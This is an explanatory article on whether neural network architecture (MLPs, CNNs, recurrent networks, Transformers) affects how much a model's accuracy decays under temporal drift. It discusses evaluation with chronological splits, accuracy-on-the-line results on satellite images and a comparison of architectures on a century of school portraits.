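# Neural network architecture and robustness to temporal drift

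## What temporal drift is and why architecture might matter

Temporal drift is change over time in the distribution of a model's data. A model learns from records collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, but people use it on later records. Wording, fashions, software and habits change in the meantime, and the model's predictions usually get worse. Architecture might affect how much worse they get, so two neural networks with different designs that classify today's photographs equally well could differ in accuracy in five years if nobody retrains them.

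Researchers usually measure the loss by comparing two scores. In-distribution performance is the score on held-out data from the training period, and future performance is the score on data from after the cutoff. The decay is the gap between them, with the sign set so that a larger value is worse.

There is some evidence that models with good initial scores can age very differently. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four standard methods on 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance. The methods were ridge regression (a linear model), two methods that combine many decision trees, and a simple neural network. The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, each trained on one year of data and tested at a randomly chosen later date. Performance got worse over time in 91% of the 128 pairings of method and dataset, even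 though the researchers had left out data with abrupt changes. On one dataset, the neural network's error began to climb steeply after a year of accurate predictions, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same training and test data.

This result does not isolate the effect of architecture. A neural network and a ridge regression differ in capacity (how much a model can fit) as well as in structure. Vela and colleagues required only that every model start within a broad band of accuracy. They also found that a single design could age differently when its settings, amount of training data or even random seed changed.

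Changes to the training method have not solved the problem either. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of six tasks with dated records, compared 13 training approaches, several of them meant to make models more robust. On every task, models performed much worse on future data than on present data, and no approach was consistently more robust than ordinary training, which minimises the average error on past data.

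### Three kinds of drift

Let X be the input and Y the label the model should predict. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), and the usual names for drift depend on which factor changes.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. Phone cameras improve and pictures of cats become sharper, but a cat is still a cat. In industry, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the examples of a replaced sensor and a change of season.
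- Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. A clinic has more flu patients in January than in July, though flu produces the same symptoms in both months.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation P(Y|X). The word "sick" in a skateboard review was once a complaint and later became praise, so the same text now calls for a different label.

*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) notes that some authors also use "concept drift" for changes in the inputs. In practice, the three kinds tend to occur together, and a falling score does not show which of them caused the drop.

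How much architecture can help depends on whether the drift is covariate shift or concept drift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. A model fails only where it learned a wrong rule for inputs that were rare or absent in training, and its architecture partly determines how it extends a rule to such inputs. Under concept drift, the right answer for some inputs changes, so no fixed model can be right about those inputs both before and after the change. One architecture can still do better than another if it relies on features whose relationship to the right answer has changed less.

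Label shift can change a model's score even if the model recognises each class as well as before. For example, suppose a test catches 90% of flu cases and correctly clears 80% of other patients. If half the patients have flu, its accuracy is 85%, and 82% of the patients it flags have flu. If one patient in ten has flu, its accuracy is 81%, and only 33% of the patients it flags have flu. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that drift detectors which monitor such scores can raise an alarm over a change in class balance alone. The same problem can affect comparisons of architectures, since the scores of two networks that make different kinds of error will change by different amounts when the class balance changes.

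### What each architecture assumes

Training data rarely single out one solution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that one training procedure can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave very differently in use. The paper found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, sometimes among models that differed only in their random seed. The solution that training returns therefore depends partly on chance. It also depends on inductive bias, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines as whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data. For example, a method that fits a straight line to points can only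 return a line, however the points are scattered. Inductive bias comes from both the training procedure and the architecture.

A small example illustrates the assumptions built into the main architecture families. Suppose a model must decide whether a row of sensor readings contains a spike. The first row is 2, 2, 7, 2, 2. Moving the spike one place to the right gives a second row, 2, 2, 2, 7, 2.

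A multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of fully connected layers. Each unit multiplies each of the five readings by a separate weight, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The weight for the third place is independent of the weight for the fourth. If every spike in the training data fell in the third place, nothing in training made the network treat the fourth place the same way, so it may miss the spike that moved. Battaglia and colleagues call the bias of such a layer very weak, because any input can affect any output and the layer doesn't reuse weights.

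A convolutional network (CNN) slides a small filter along the row. A filter with weights −1, 2, −1 turns the original row into −5, 10, −5, which becomes 0, 10, 0 after the network sets negative values to zero. The shifted row becomes 0, 0, 10. The response moves with the spike, a property known as translation equivariance. If the network then keeps only the largest value, both rows give 10. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a convolutional layer as a fully connected layer restricted so that each output depends only on nearby inputs and all positions share the same weights. A fully connected layer from five inputs to three outputs needs 15 weights, while this filter needs three. Assuming locality suits images and other physical data because, as *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) puts it, objects that are close together are more likely to interact.

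A recurrent network processes the readings in order and keeps a running state. At each step it uses the same rule to combine the new reading with the previous state. Suppose the rule is to halve the old state and add the new reading. The original row produces the states 2, 3, 8.5, 6.25 and 5.125. The shifted row ends higher, at 6.375, because its spike came later and had less time to fade. Real recurrent networks learn their rule, and the common versions have gates that control how much of the old state survives, but all of them are built on the assumption that order matters and that one rule fits every step.

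A Transformer relies on self-attention. For each place in the row, it computes a score against every place, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average. If the score is the product of two readings, a 2 scores 4 against another 2 and 14 against the 7. The standard weighting function (softmax) then puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the 7, wherever it is in the row. This calculation does not depend on distance or order, so the average of all five outputs is the same for both rows. Transformers therefore add a position code to each input to distinguish, for example, the third place from the fourth. They can learn to give neighbours more weight than distant places, but the architecture does not require it.

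These assumptions constrain the weights, and whether the constraints help depends on the data. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), convolution has a clear computational advantage as long as locality and translational invariance are well founded. Battaglia and colleagues note that a mismatched bias can lower performance by constraining the model too strongly.

### Calendar time and time inside a sequence

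Recurrent networks are designed to process sequences, but that alone is no reason to expect them to cope well with temporal drift. When a recurrent network processes a product review, it carries its state from the first word to the last, then resets it for the next review. Its weights stay as they were at the training cutoff. The state therefore tracks the order of words within a review, but not whether the review dates from 2014 or 2023.

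Battaglia and colleagues list invariance to "time translation" as a property of recurrent layers, meaning that they apply the same rule at every step of a sequence. Their example is a physical process whose outcome should not depend on the time of day. This invariance does not protect a model when the rule governing the data changes over the years.

The distinction is somewhat less clear in forecasting, where the input sequence consists of recent measurements. The inputs therefore reflect a change even if the model's weights are old. This is true of any architecture with the same inputs, not only recurrent ones.

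### Three predictions

A strong inductive bias may help by making a model less dependent on accidental patterns in the training data. For example, photographers in the training years might always centre the face, while later photographers place it lower. An MLP may have tied its decision to particular pixels, whereas a CNN applies the same filters everywhere and should lose less accuracy. However, an architecture protects only against the changes its assumptions cover, so convolution helps when the face moves but not when hairstyles change.

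The opposite prediction is that a strong bias hurts, because it makes a network better at picking up cues that belong to one period. If hairstyle separates men from women very well in 1960, a CNN will pick it up more sharply than an MLP and will suffer more when styles change. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, reached this conclusion after comparing architecture families on school portraits, product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. On the portraits and reviews, the families that fitted the training period most closely tended to lose the most afterwards. On the abstracts, no family had a clear advantage initially, and the main families decayed by similar amounts. Their explanation fits this pattern, but they call their analysis descriptive and did not isolate the cues responsible.

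A model may also lose more accuracy under drift simply because it started with more. On a task with two equally common classes, where random guessing is right half the time, a model with 90% accuracy can fall 40 points before it reaches chance, while a model with 60% can fall only 10.

A third possibility is that architecture makes no difference once present accuracy is equal. If models of many designs fall on one line in a plot of future against present accuracy, two networks that score alike today should score about alike later, and a better architecture helps only by raising today's score. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence against a strict version of this view, since their models had equal held-out scores and still diverged. But differences between random seeds only scatter models around the line, and for architecture to matter, one family of models would have to lie consistently above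 or below it.

Comparing models with equal accuracy on present data can therefore distinguish the three predictions. The CNN should do better than the MLP on future data if a strong bias helps, and worse if it hurts. It is quite possible that the answer varies with the kind of drift, since the same CNN could have an advantage when framing changes and a disadvantage when fashion changes.

### Why a random split hides drift

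The standard way to test a model is to shuffle all the records, train on most of them and test on the rest. The training and test data then cover the same dates, so there is no drift between them. A time-based split uses records from before a cutoff for training and records from after it for testing.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether the data are split randomly or chronologically. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian icebreaker from about 3.88 million once-per-second records. Under a random split, almost every test record has training records from a second or so before and after it, so a flexible model can score well by filling in the gap between them. Two methods based on decision trees reached an R² of 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Under a chronological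 split they scored −0.36 and −0.10, which is worse than always guessing the average of the test data. The regularised linear models improved under the chronological split and overtook the tree methods. The study included no neural networks, but it shows that a random split can reverse the ranking of model families as well as inflate their scores.

The same problem affects large pretrained networks. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, tested three published models that identify the type of service behind encrypted internet traffic. All three exceeded 90% macro-F1 (a score that weights each class equally) under a random split. Their scores dropped to roughly 75% when the same eleven-month dataset was split by date instead, with a cutoff of 6 May 2021. The score of the one model with a state-space architecture, a relative of recurrent networks, fell about as far as the others.

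Rankings do not always change so much. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), a study of models that predict how far items spread online, found that enforcing chronological order changed the top-ranked model on one of four datasets. On the other three, the top-ranked model did not change, but the models in second and third place did.

A single time-based split is not enough either. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared a linear model and two neural networks that predict clicks on advertisements. It measured their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. For one starting date, all three models scored about 0.014 higher on a random split than on a time-based split. For another, the difference was close to zero. Some days are easier to predict than others, and an easy test day can hide drift. Researchers can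 address this by repeating the test with several cutoffs and several later periods, and setting out the results in a table called a drift matrix.

The in-distribution score needs similar care, because decay depends on it as much as on the future score. *WILDS* (2020), an earlier benchmark of distribution shifts, calls measuring a performance drop "a crucial but subtle question", because practical constraints often rule out the ideal comparison set.

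### What a comparison must hold fixed

To credit a difference in decay to architecture, researchers need to keep the following the same for every model:

- The data. All models need the same training and test records, and the amount of training data should not vary from one period to another.
- The time split. This includes the cutoff, the test periods and the records used for choosing settings. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) raised average performance by about 2% just by changing how it divided older records between training and validation.
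- Capacity. A larger network may fit its training period more closely whatever its design. The number of trainable parameters is a rough measure.
- Tuning effort. Each family should get an equal search for good settings, and no part of that search should use data from the future. Several random seeds per model are also necessary, to show how much of a difference is chance.
- Pretraining. A network pretrained on later text may already contain the vocabulary of the test period. How researchers use the pretrained part matters too: when Liu and colleagues kept it frozen and trained only a small output layer, their three models fell from roughly 75% to between 20% and 50%.
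- Input format. A model that receives whole exercises, words or bytes depends on different details from one that receives broad categories.

Few studies do all of this, and a study of school exercises shows what happens when one doesn't. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) used data from five school years to predict whether students would answer their next exercise correctly. The largest year had more than twenty times as much data as the smallest, so they drew samples of equal size from each. They then tested every model on its own year and on later ones, and fitted a straight line to the AUC scores. The results for the three neural networks were as follows:

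| Network | Input | Trainable parameters | Fitted AUC in training year | Loss per year | Fitted AUC after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Skill | 734,026 | 0.743 | 0.020 | 0.664 |
| Self-attention | Skill | 262,982 | 0.879 | 0.028 | 0.767 |
| Self-attention | Exercise | 12,400,658 | 0.921 | 0.049 | 0.725 |

Lee and colleagues' results give only limited support to their conclusion that attention appears to be the main reason for the faster decline. The recurrent network lost the least of the three, but it started far lower and was still the worst after four years. Capacity alone cannot explain the ordering, since the recurrent network declined more slowly than a smaller attention model. However, the switch from skills to individual exercises, which came with a much larger network, was associated with a difference of 0.021 per year in the rate of decline, compared with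 only 0.008 for the switch from recurrence to attention with the same kind of input. Lee and colleagues also chose the settings of all three networks on a sample drawn from all five years, so the tuning used data from the future.

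## Satellite images: does future accuracy simply follow present accuracy?

The main evidence that architecture makes no difference once present accuracy is equal comes from satellite images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested models on FMoW-WILDS, a dataset in which a model must assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping mall or road bridge. The models trained on 76,863 images taken around the world between 2002 and 2013, and were then tested on 11,327 other images from the same years and 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

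The study plotted future accuracy against present accuracy for 162 models, ranging from random forests, which combine many decision trees, to deep convolutional networks. After both axes were rescaled, a straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.984, so present accuracy accounted for 98.4% of the variation in future accuracy. Without knowing a model's design, one could predict its accuracy on the newer images quite well from its accuracy on the older ones.

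### The probit scale

The rescaling, called the probit transform, replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, because 84.1% of the area lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, and 97.7% becomes 2.

On the probit scale, going from 84.1% to 97.7% accuracy counts as much as going from 50% to 84.1%. The first gain is only 14 percentage points, compared with 34 for the second, but it removes about six out of every seven remaining errors. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a trend that covers both weak and strong models has to bend near the top of an ordinary plot. The probit scale has no upper limit, and Miller and colleagues found that their trends were straighter on it.

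### Why the drop in accuracy is a poor measure

Models on the same probit line can lose very different numbers of percentage points in accuracy. The table below shows an invented example with two models and two kinds of drift. The first kind of drift subtracts 0.2 from every model's probit score, and the second multiplies it by 0.7.

| Present accuracy | Future accuracy, 0.2 subtracted | Drop in points | Future accuracy, multiplied by 0.7 | Drop in points |
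|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | 52.1% | 7.9 | 57.0% | 3.0 |
| 84.1% | 78.8% | 5.3 | 75.8% | 8.3 |

The weaker model loses more accuracy under the first drift, and the stronger model loses more under the second. Both models are exactly on the line each time, so neither is more robust than its present accuracy predicts. A researcher who looked only at the drops in accuracy would wrongly conclude that one architecture is more robust.

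Miller and colleagues therefore recommend plotting new models against the line. A model's effective robustness is its future accuracy minus the future accuracy that the line predicts for it. If the stronger model in the table scored 81% under the first drift instead of 78.8%, its effective robustness would be 2.2 points. Researchers can apply the same test to any dated collection, such as school portraits, if they have trained enough models on it. The three networks in Lee and colleagues' study of school exercises are too few to establish a line. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) takes a similar approach to language models, removing the effect of in-domain performance before checking whether success on one unfamiliar test set correlates with success on another.

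Effective robustness can also mislead. Suppose the 84.1% model ignores its input half the time and guesses at random between two equally common classes. Under the first drift, its accuracy falls from about 67% to 64%. The line predicts just under 60% for a model that starts at 67%, so it appears to have almost five points of effective robustness, even though it is less accurate than the original model in both periods. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing any good model with random guesses can lift it above the line. A comparison of architectures should therefore report both future accuracy and effective robustness.

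### Which architectures were on the line

The neural networks in the paper's satellite experiment were all CNNs, from the early AlexNet to ResNets, DenseNets and designs found by automated search. The experiment included no MLPs or vision Transformers. Vision Transformers, which apply self-attention to patches of an image, do appear elsewhere in the paper.

The only Transformer in the experiment was one of two versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the web. The other version was a CNN. The researchers froze both encoders and trained only an output layer on the satellite images. Both models stayed close to the line, but one frozen Transformer is weak evidence about Transformers in general.

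The older methods in the experiment make the comparison more varied, since several of them, such as logistic regression, work directly on pixels and have no built-in assumption of locality. They are also much less accurate than a good CNN, so a line through both groups could hide a difference that would appear at equal accuracy. Miller and colleagues partly dealt with this by training weaker ResNets, some on as few as 1,000 images. They also varied the depth from 18 to 101 layers, changed the training settings and scored the networks after every pass through the data. All these changes moved the ResNets along the same line. Capacity, tuning and the amount of training data confuse many comparisons of decay, but they seem to distort this one little once present accuracy is taken into account.

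### Why there might be a line at all

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are two equally common classes and each image is a list of d numbers. Images of one class scatter around a point μ and images of the other around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier separates them according to a direction w of length one. Its accuracy depends only on how far apart the classes are in that direction, relative to their spread:

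probit(present accuracy) = (w · μ) / σ

Now let the data drift. The class centre μ is multiplied by α and moves a distance β in a random direction Δ, while the spread is multiplied by γ. Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula gives

probit(future accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(present accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (w · Δ)

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. Two classifiers with equal present accuracy can differ only in the second term. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so w · Δ and the second term are both close to zero.

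The argument assumes that the drift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. The changing hairstyles in school portraits are a plausible exception. They may move the data in a direction that a network relies on, which can make the second term large. Networks that rely on hairstyle to different degrees would then change in accuracy by different amounts, even if they started out equally accurate. Miller and colleagues show that the linear relationship also fails if the data's spread changes by different proportions in different directions, or if a model was pretrained on data that contain information about the shift.

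### Where the line moved or failed

Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, improved both present and future accuracy on the satellite images but left the models on the same line. On iWildCam-WILDS, where models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras and are tested on photographs from new cameras, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may help a network cope with a new viewpoint, which is of little use for satellite images because they are all taken from above.

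Architecture still made little difference within each group. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights) set to zero, ten architectures fell on their group's line to within measurement error. The one exception, AlexNet trained from scratch, fell slightly below its line. So comparing a pretrained Transformer with a CNN trained from scratch could show a gap in effective robustness that came entirely from pretraining.

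Camelyon17-WILDS tests whether models can detect tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Accuracy on the new hospital had no clear linear relationship with accuracy on the original ones. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The R² was 0.40, and averaging each model over ten random seeds gave 0.39, so randomness in training does not explain the spread.

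Architecture could be part of the explanation, but the training procedure clearly mattered a lot. When the researchers randomly altered colours during training to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, the R² rose to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over seeds. The new hospital's images also came from only ten slides, so many were similar, and a model that failed on one would probably fail on others.

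*Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) used the same tissue images, Camelyon17, to compare ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, with a version whose response rotates with the image in quarter turns. After training on a related set of tumour images, the modified network was 2.25 points more accurate and did better on nine of ten slides. However, this comparison doesn't show whether the modified network did better on the shifted data than its accuracy on the original data would predict. It may simply have been more accurate to begin with.

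### How much of this is about time

The main satellite plot mixes temporal drift with geography. It compares average worldwide accuracy on present images with accuracy on future images in the worst of five regions, usually Africa. Miller and colleagues also plotted average future accuracy, and they repeated both plots for images from 2013 to 2016. All four fitted lines had an R² above 0.98, so the trend does not depend on the worst-region measure.

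Two future periods and one training cutoff are still too few to show how decay grows with the temporal gap. *Wild-Time* adds a little evidence with FMoW-Time, a task that trains models on the satellite images from 2002 to 2015 and tests them on those from 2016 and 2017. Ordinary training gave 58.07% accuracy in-distribution and 54.07% on future images, and models did better on test images closer in time to the training data. But the benchmark used one architecture per dataset, here a DenseNet, so its results don't show whether another architecture would have lost less accuracy.

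Because the models' accuracies vary widely, an R² of 0.984 still leaves room for meaningful differences between architectures. The typical distance from such a line is about an eighth of the overall spread in future scores. If the spread were 0.5 on the probit scale, that distance would be about 0.06, or roughly 2.5 percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. If other architectures lost four points over time, one that consistently lost only two would halve the decay, yet it might barely change the R². Miller and colleagues conjecture that ordinarily trained models stay within one point of the line. A sharper test would compare the average distance from the line for each architecture family.

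### When better models do worse

Later research found conditions that reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version of the satellite data in which an image's region gave a misleading hint about its label. They also corrupted the training labels at random, with a probability of 0.5, and compared more than 400 CNNs. Among networks that had memorised the corrupted labels, higher present accuracy went with lower accuracy on the original FMoW-WILDS test images. The trend was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive for networks that had not fully memorised the corrupted ones.

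Architecture could matter indirectly here. The networks that did not fully memorise the labels included narrower ones and some that stopped training early or had stronger regularisation. A design that memorises more easily could therefore lose more accuracy over time on data with many wrong labels and a misleading shortcut. This would be an effect of capacity as much as of inductive bias.

A positive trend can also hide a reversal in part of the test data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, including CNNs and vision Transformers. They searched each shifted test set for images on which the models with better in-distribution accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and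 accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 selected this way.

A search for negative correlations could find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak correlation, so difficulty alone did not explain the reversal. They did not test satellite images or splits by date, but their result means that even when average future accuracy follows present accuracy in a straight line, the best present model could still be a bad choice for large groups of future images.

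The choice of benchmark may also make a line more likely. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable cues, and showed that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still had a line, which they take as a sign that these benchmarks do not test such reliance. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. On this view, the satellite result may show that land use and satellite imagery changed in a fairly harmless way between 2002 and 2018, and architectures might differ in robustness if a change made the cues they use unreliable.

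Two recent studies examined network features while accounting for in-distribution accuracy, and both gave some support to the original result. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on artificial changes of gradually increasing strength. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their better in-distribution accuracy explained the advantage. With that effect removed, the correlation between size and accuracy on the altered images was −0.358 within DeiT3, a family of vision Transformers. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) altered the attention patterns of vision Transformers by varying amounts and compared the resulting models at matched accuracy. Effective robustness did not follow the changes in attention. These comparisons were between versions of a Transformer, so they do not show whether a Transformer and a CNN with equal accuracy today would lose accuracy at the same rate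 over time.

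## School portraits, 1905–2013: four image architectures compared

Holzinger and Colletti compared CNNs, vision Transformers and MLPs using a century of American school portraits. They trained each model to tell male from female students in portraits up to a certain year, then tested it on portraits from later years. The largest CNN lost 13.7 percentage points of accuracy on later years, almost twice as much as the smallest MLP, which lost 7.1. But the CNN was still more accurate on those years, at 79.0% compared with 62.3% for the MLP.

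### The portraits

The photographs come from 949 high-school yearbooks that local libraries had scanned. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) converted the pages to greyscale, kept only the students who faced the camera, and warped each face to a common average shape. This left 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013, of which 53.4% show women. A classifier based on edge patterns assigned the sex labels, and crowd workers settled the difficult cases.

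The warping puts the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place in every portrait. A CNN's ability to recognise a pattern wherever it appears is therefore less useful here than on ordinary photographs. If convolution helps, it is probably because each filter covers only a small region.

Hairstyles changed a lot over the century. Ginosar and colleagues found finger waves in the 1930s, the "winged" flip and distinctive glasses in the 1960s, Afros and long hair in the 1970s, and perms in the 1980s. Men's clothing changed much less because the suit was the default throughout the 20th century.

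Students also smiled more over the century, and women consistently smiled more than men. A model trained on early portraits could learn to associate a broad smile with women. If men later smile as broadly as women once did, the model will misclassify them, even though women still smile more than men in any given year.

The portraits are spread very unevenly over time. *Wild-Time* counted 37,189 from 1930 onwards, which leaves only about 730 for 1905–1929. In that benchmark, ordinary training gave 97.99% accuracy on the years up to 1970 and 79.50% on later years. *Wild-Time* tried several cutoff years and chose the one with the largest drop in accuracy.

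### The models

Holzinger and Colletti trained MLPs, CNNs, ResNets and vision Transformers (ViTs) on the portraits. A ResNet is a CNN with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train.

Each family came in three sizes. The small versions had 75,000 to 98,000 parameters, the medium ones 400,000 to 545,000, and the large ones 2.1 to 2.2 million.

The researchers also tested nine frozen pretrained encoders with 21.6 to 92.9 million parameters. Some were trained on labelled photographs, some on captioned images, and others on unlabelled images. For the smallest encoders, the trainable output layer has 770 parameters, made up of one weight per class for each of 384 features, plus two constants.

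The researchers trained all models with the same optimiser and a fixed number of passes through the data, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The shared training setup avoids tuning one family more than another, but it may still suit some designs better than others.

### Building a drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti present each model's scores in a drift matrix. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 portraits from each of three decades.

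A single split of each decade's 1,000 portraits sets aside 700 for training and holds out 300. Three models train on cumulative data. The first learns from 700 portraits from the 1950s, the second from 1,400 from the 1950s and 1960s, and the third from 2,100 from all three decades. Every model is tested on every decade. The test uses only the 300 held-out portraits for decades in the model's training data, and all 1,000 for later decades, because the model has seen none of them.

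The results might be as follows:

| Trained through | Accuracy on 1950s | Accuracy on 1960s | Accuracy on 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 1960s | 90% | 92% | 78% |
| 1970s | 88% | 90% | 88% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each model's accuracy on the last decade it trained on. The three cells above the diagonal show accuracy on later decades, and the cells below it show accuracy on earlier ones. The summary scores exclude the cells below the diagonal.

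Let M(i, j) be the accuracy on period j of a model trained through period i. The summary scores are:

in-distribution score = average of M(i, i) over all i

future score = average of M(i, j) over all pairs with j > i

decay = in-distribution score − future score

In the example, the in-distribution score is (90 + 92 + 88)/3 = 90%, the future score is (80 + 70 + 78)/3 = 76%, and the decay is 14 points. For error measures, where lower is better, the decay is the future score minus the in-distribution score.

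A forgetting curve uses the same table to show how accuracy changes with the temporal gap. For a gap of ℓ periods, it averages over all the cutoffs that have a test period that far ahead:

F(ℓ) = average of M(i, i + ℓ) over all i

Here F(0) is 90%, F(1) is (80 + 78)/2 = 79%, and F(2) is 70%.

Earlier work used similar tables. Wild-Time took the model trained at each date and tested it on portraits from the next ten years. Böther, Robroek, Holzinger and colleagues (2023) scored every model on every time window in *Modyn*, a system for retraining models as new data arrive. Modyn's main summary uses only the newest model available before each window. In the example, those models score 80% for the 1960s and 78% for the 1970s, an average of 79%. The future score is lower, at 76%, because it also counts the 1950s model's performance in the 1970s, when a newer model was available. Modyn's summary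 therefore suits a system that is kept up to date, while the future score also covers models left unchanged for decades.

The real portrait matrix has 104 yearly periods, because a few years had too few portraits, and 5,356 future cells with an average gap of 35 periods. The earliest cutoff contributes 103 of these cells and the second-to-last only one. At least 20 periods fall before 1930, and they supply more than a third of the future cells but may make up only about a fifth of the diagonal. Models with very few training portraits therefore count for more in the future score than in the in-distribution score, which tends to enlarge the decay.

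The future score also depends on how difficult the later portraits are. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) found in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that the two sexes became harder to separate in the decades after 1955–1964, so even a newly trained model may be unable to recover some of the lost accuracy.

### The scores

The table below gives results for the 12 networks trained on the portraits. Holzinger and Colletti list future accuracy and decay, which add up to the in-distribution accuracy.

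| Model | Parameters | In-distribution accuracy | Future accuracy | Decay in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-S | 98,000 | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 |
| MLP-M | 410,000 | 85.7% | 73.0% | 12.7 |
| MLP-L | 2.1 million | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 |
| CNN-S | 94,000 | 87.0% | 74.7% | 12.3 |
| CNN-M | 542,000 | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 |
| CNN-L | 2.1 million | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| ResNet-S | 98,000 | 87.3% | 75.0% | 12.3 |
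| ResNet-M | 400,000 | 88.9% | 75.8% | 13.1 |
| ResNet-L | 2.1 million | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 |
| ViT-S | 75,000 | 74.2% | 64.6% | 9.6 |
| ViT-M | 545,000 | 76.2% | 66.1% | 10.1 |
| ViT-L | 2.2 million | 68.3% | 60.3% | 8.0 |

One passage in the paper mistakenly gives MLP-S's starting accuracy as 62.3%, which the results table lists as its future accuracy. The starting accuracy was about 69.4%, close to the 69.3% the paper gives elsewhere.

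The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. DINOv3-S, which was trained on images without labels, lost the least of these, but it had the lowest future accuracy of all 21 models, at 57.9%. The best frozen encoder was ConvNeXt-S, a modern CNN, which fell from 79.8% to 70.6%. It was still less accurate on future years than the medium and large MLPs. One possible reason is that small grey faces look very different from the photographs these encoders were trained on.

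Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best held-out accuracy is often the least robust, and advise people to consider how long a model will run before they retrain it. On the portraits, however, CNN-L had the highest accuracy both in-distribution and on average in future years, so it would still be the best choice for those years. MLP-S's accuracy decayed least, but it ranked 16th of 21 on future accuracy.

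The contrast between CNNs and MLPs also depends heavily on which MLP is used. MLP-M and MLP-L lost 12.7 and 12.2 points, about as much as the small CNN and the small ResNet. Increasing the MLP from 98,000 to 410,000 parameters raised decay by 5.6 points, whereas switching from the large MLP to a CNN of about the same size raised decay by only 1.5 points.

MLP-S may be too narrow for the task. Each portrait enters the network as three copies of a 32 × 32 grid, or 3,072 numbers, so with 98,000 weights the first layer can have only about 32 units. A CNN can use the same number of weights much more effectively because it reuses its filters across the image.

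Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of inductive bias from that of capacity, because they did not match the families for capacity and the smallest MLP, CNN and ResNet each lost less than the larger versions. Parameter counts within each size class are fairly close, but an MLP and a CNN with the same number of parameters can have very different abilities.

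The vision Transformer ViT-L had the smallest decay of the large networks, but its in-distribution accuracy was eight points below that of ViT-M, which has a quarter of the parameters. The training recipe may have suited the larger model badly, in which case its small decay could reflect poor training rather than robustness from self-attention.

The study does not include significance tests, and Holzinger and Colletti warn that seeds and settings could change the detailed rankings. All five seeds used the same split of the portraits, so they show how much results vary with training but not with the choice of held-out portraits. Periods before 1930 averaged at most about 11 held-out portraits, so a single mistake could change a diagonal cell by nine points. A difference such as 13.7 against 13.9 points therefore means little. The gap between the CNNs and the smallest MLP is much larger, but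 comparing MLP-S with MLP-M suggests that capacity explains a good part of it.

### Forgetting curves

In the forgetting curves, the CNNs and ResNets start near 90% accuracy at a gap of zero and fall most steeply. The other models start lower and decline more slowly. The curves cross as the gap widens, and every model ends up near 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Holzinger and Colletti take this to mean that the families that led at first lose their advantage on the most distant years.

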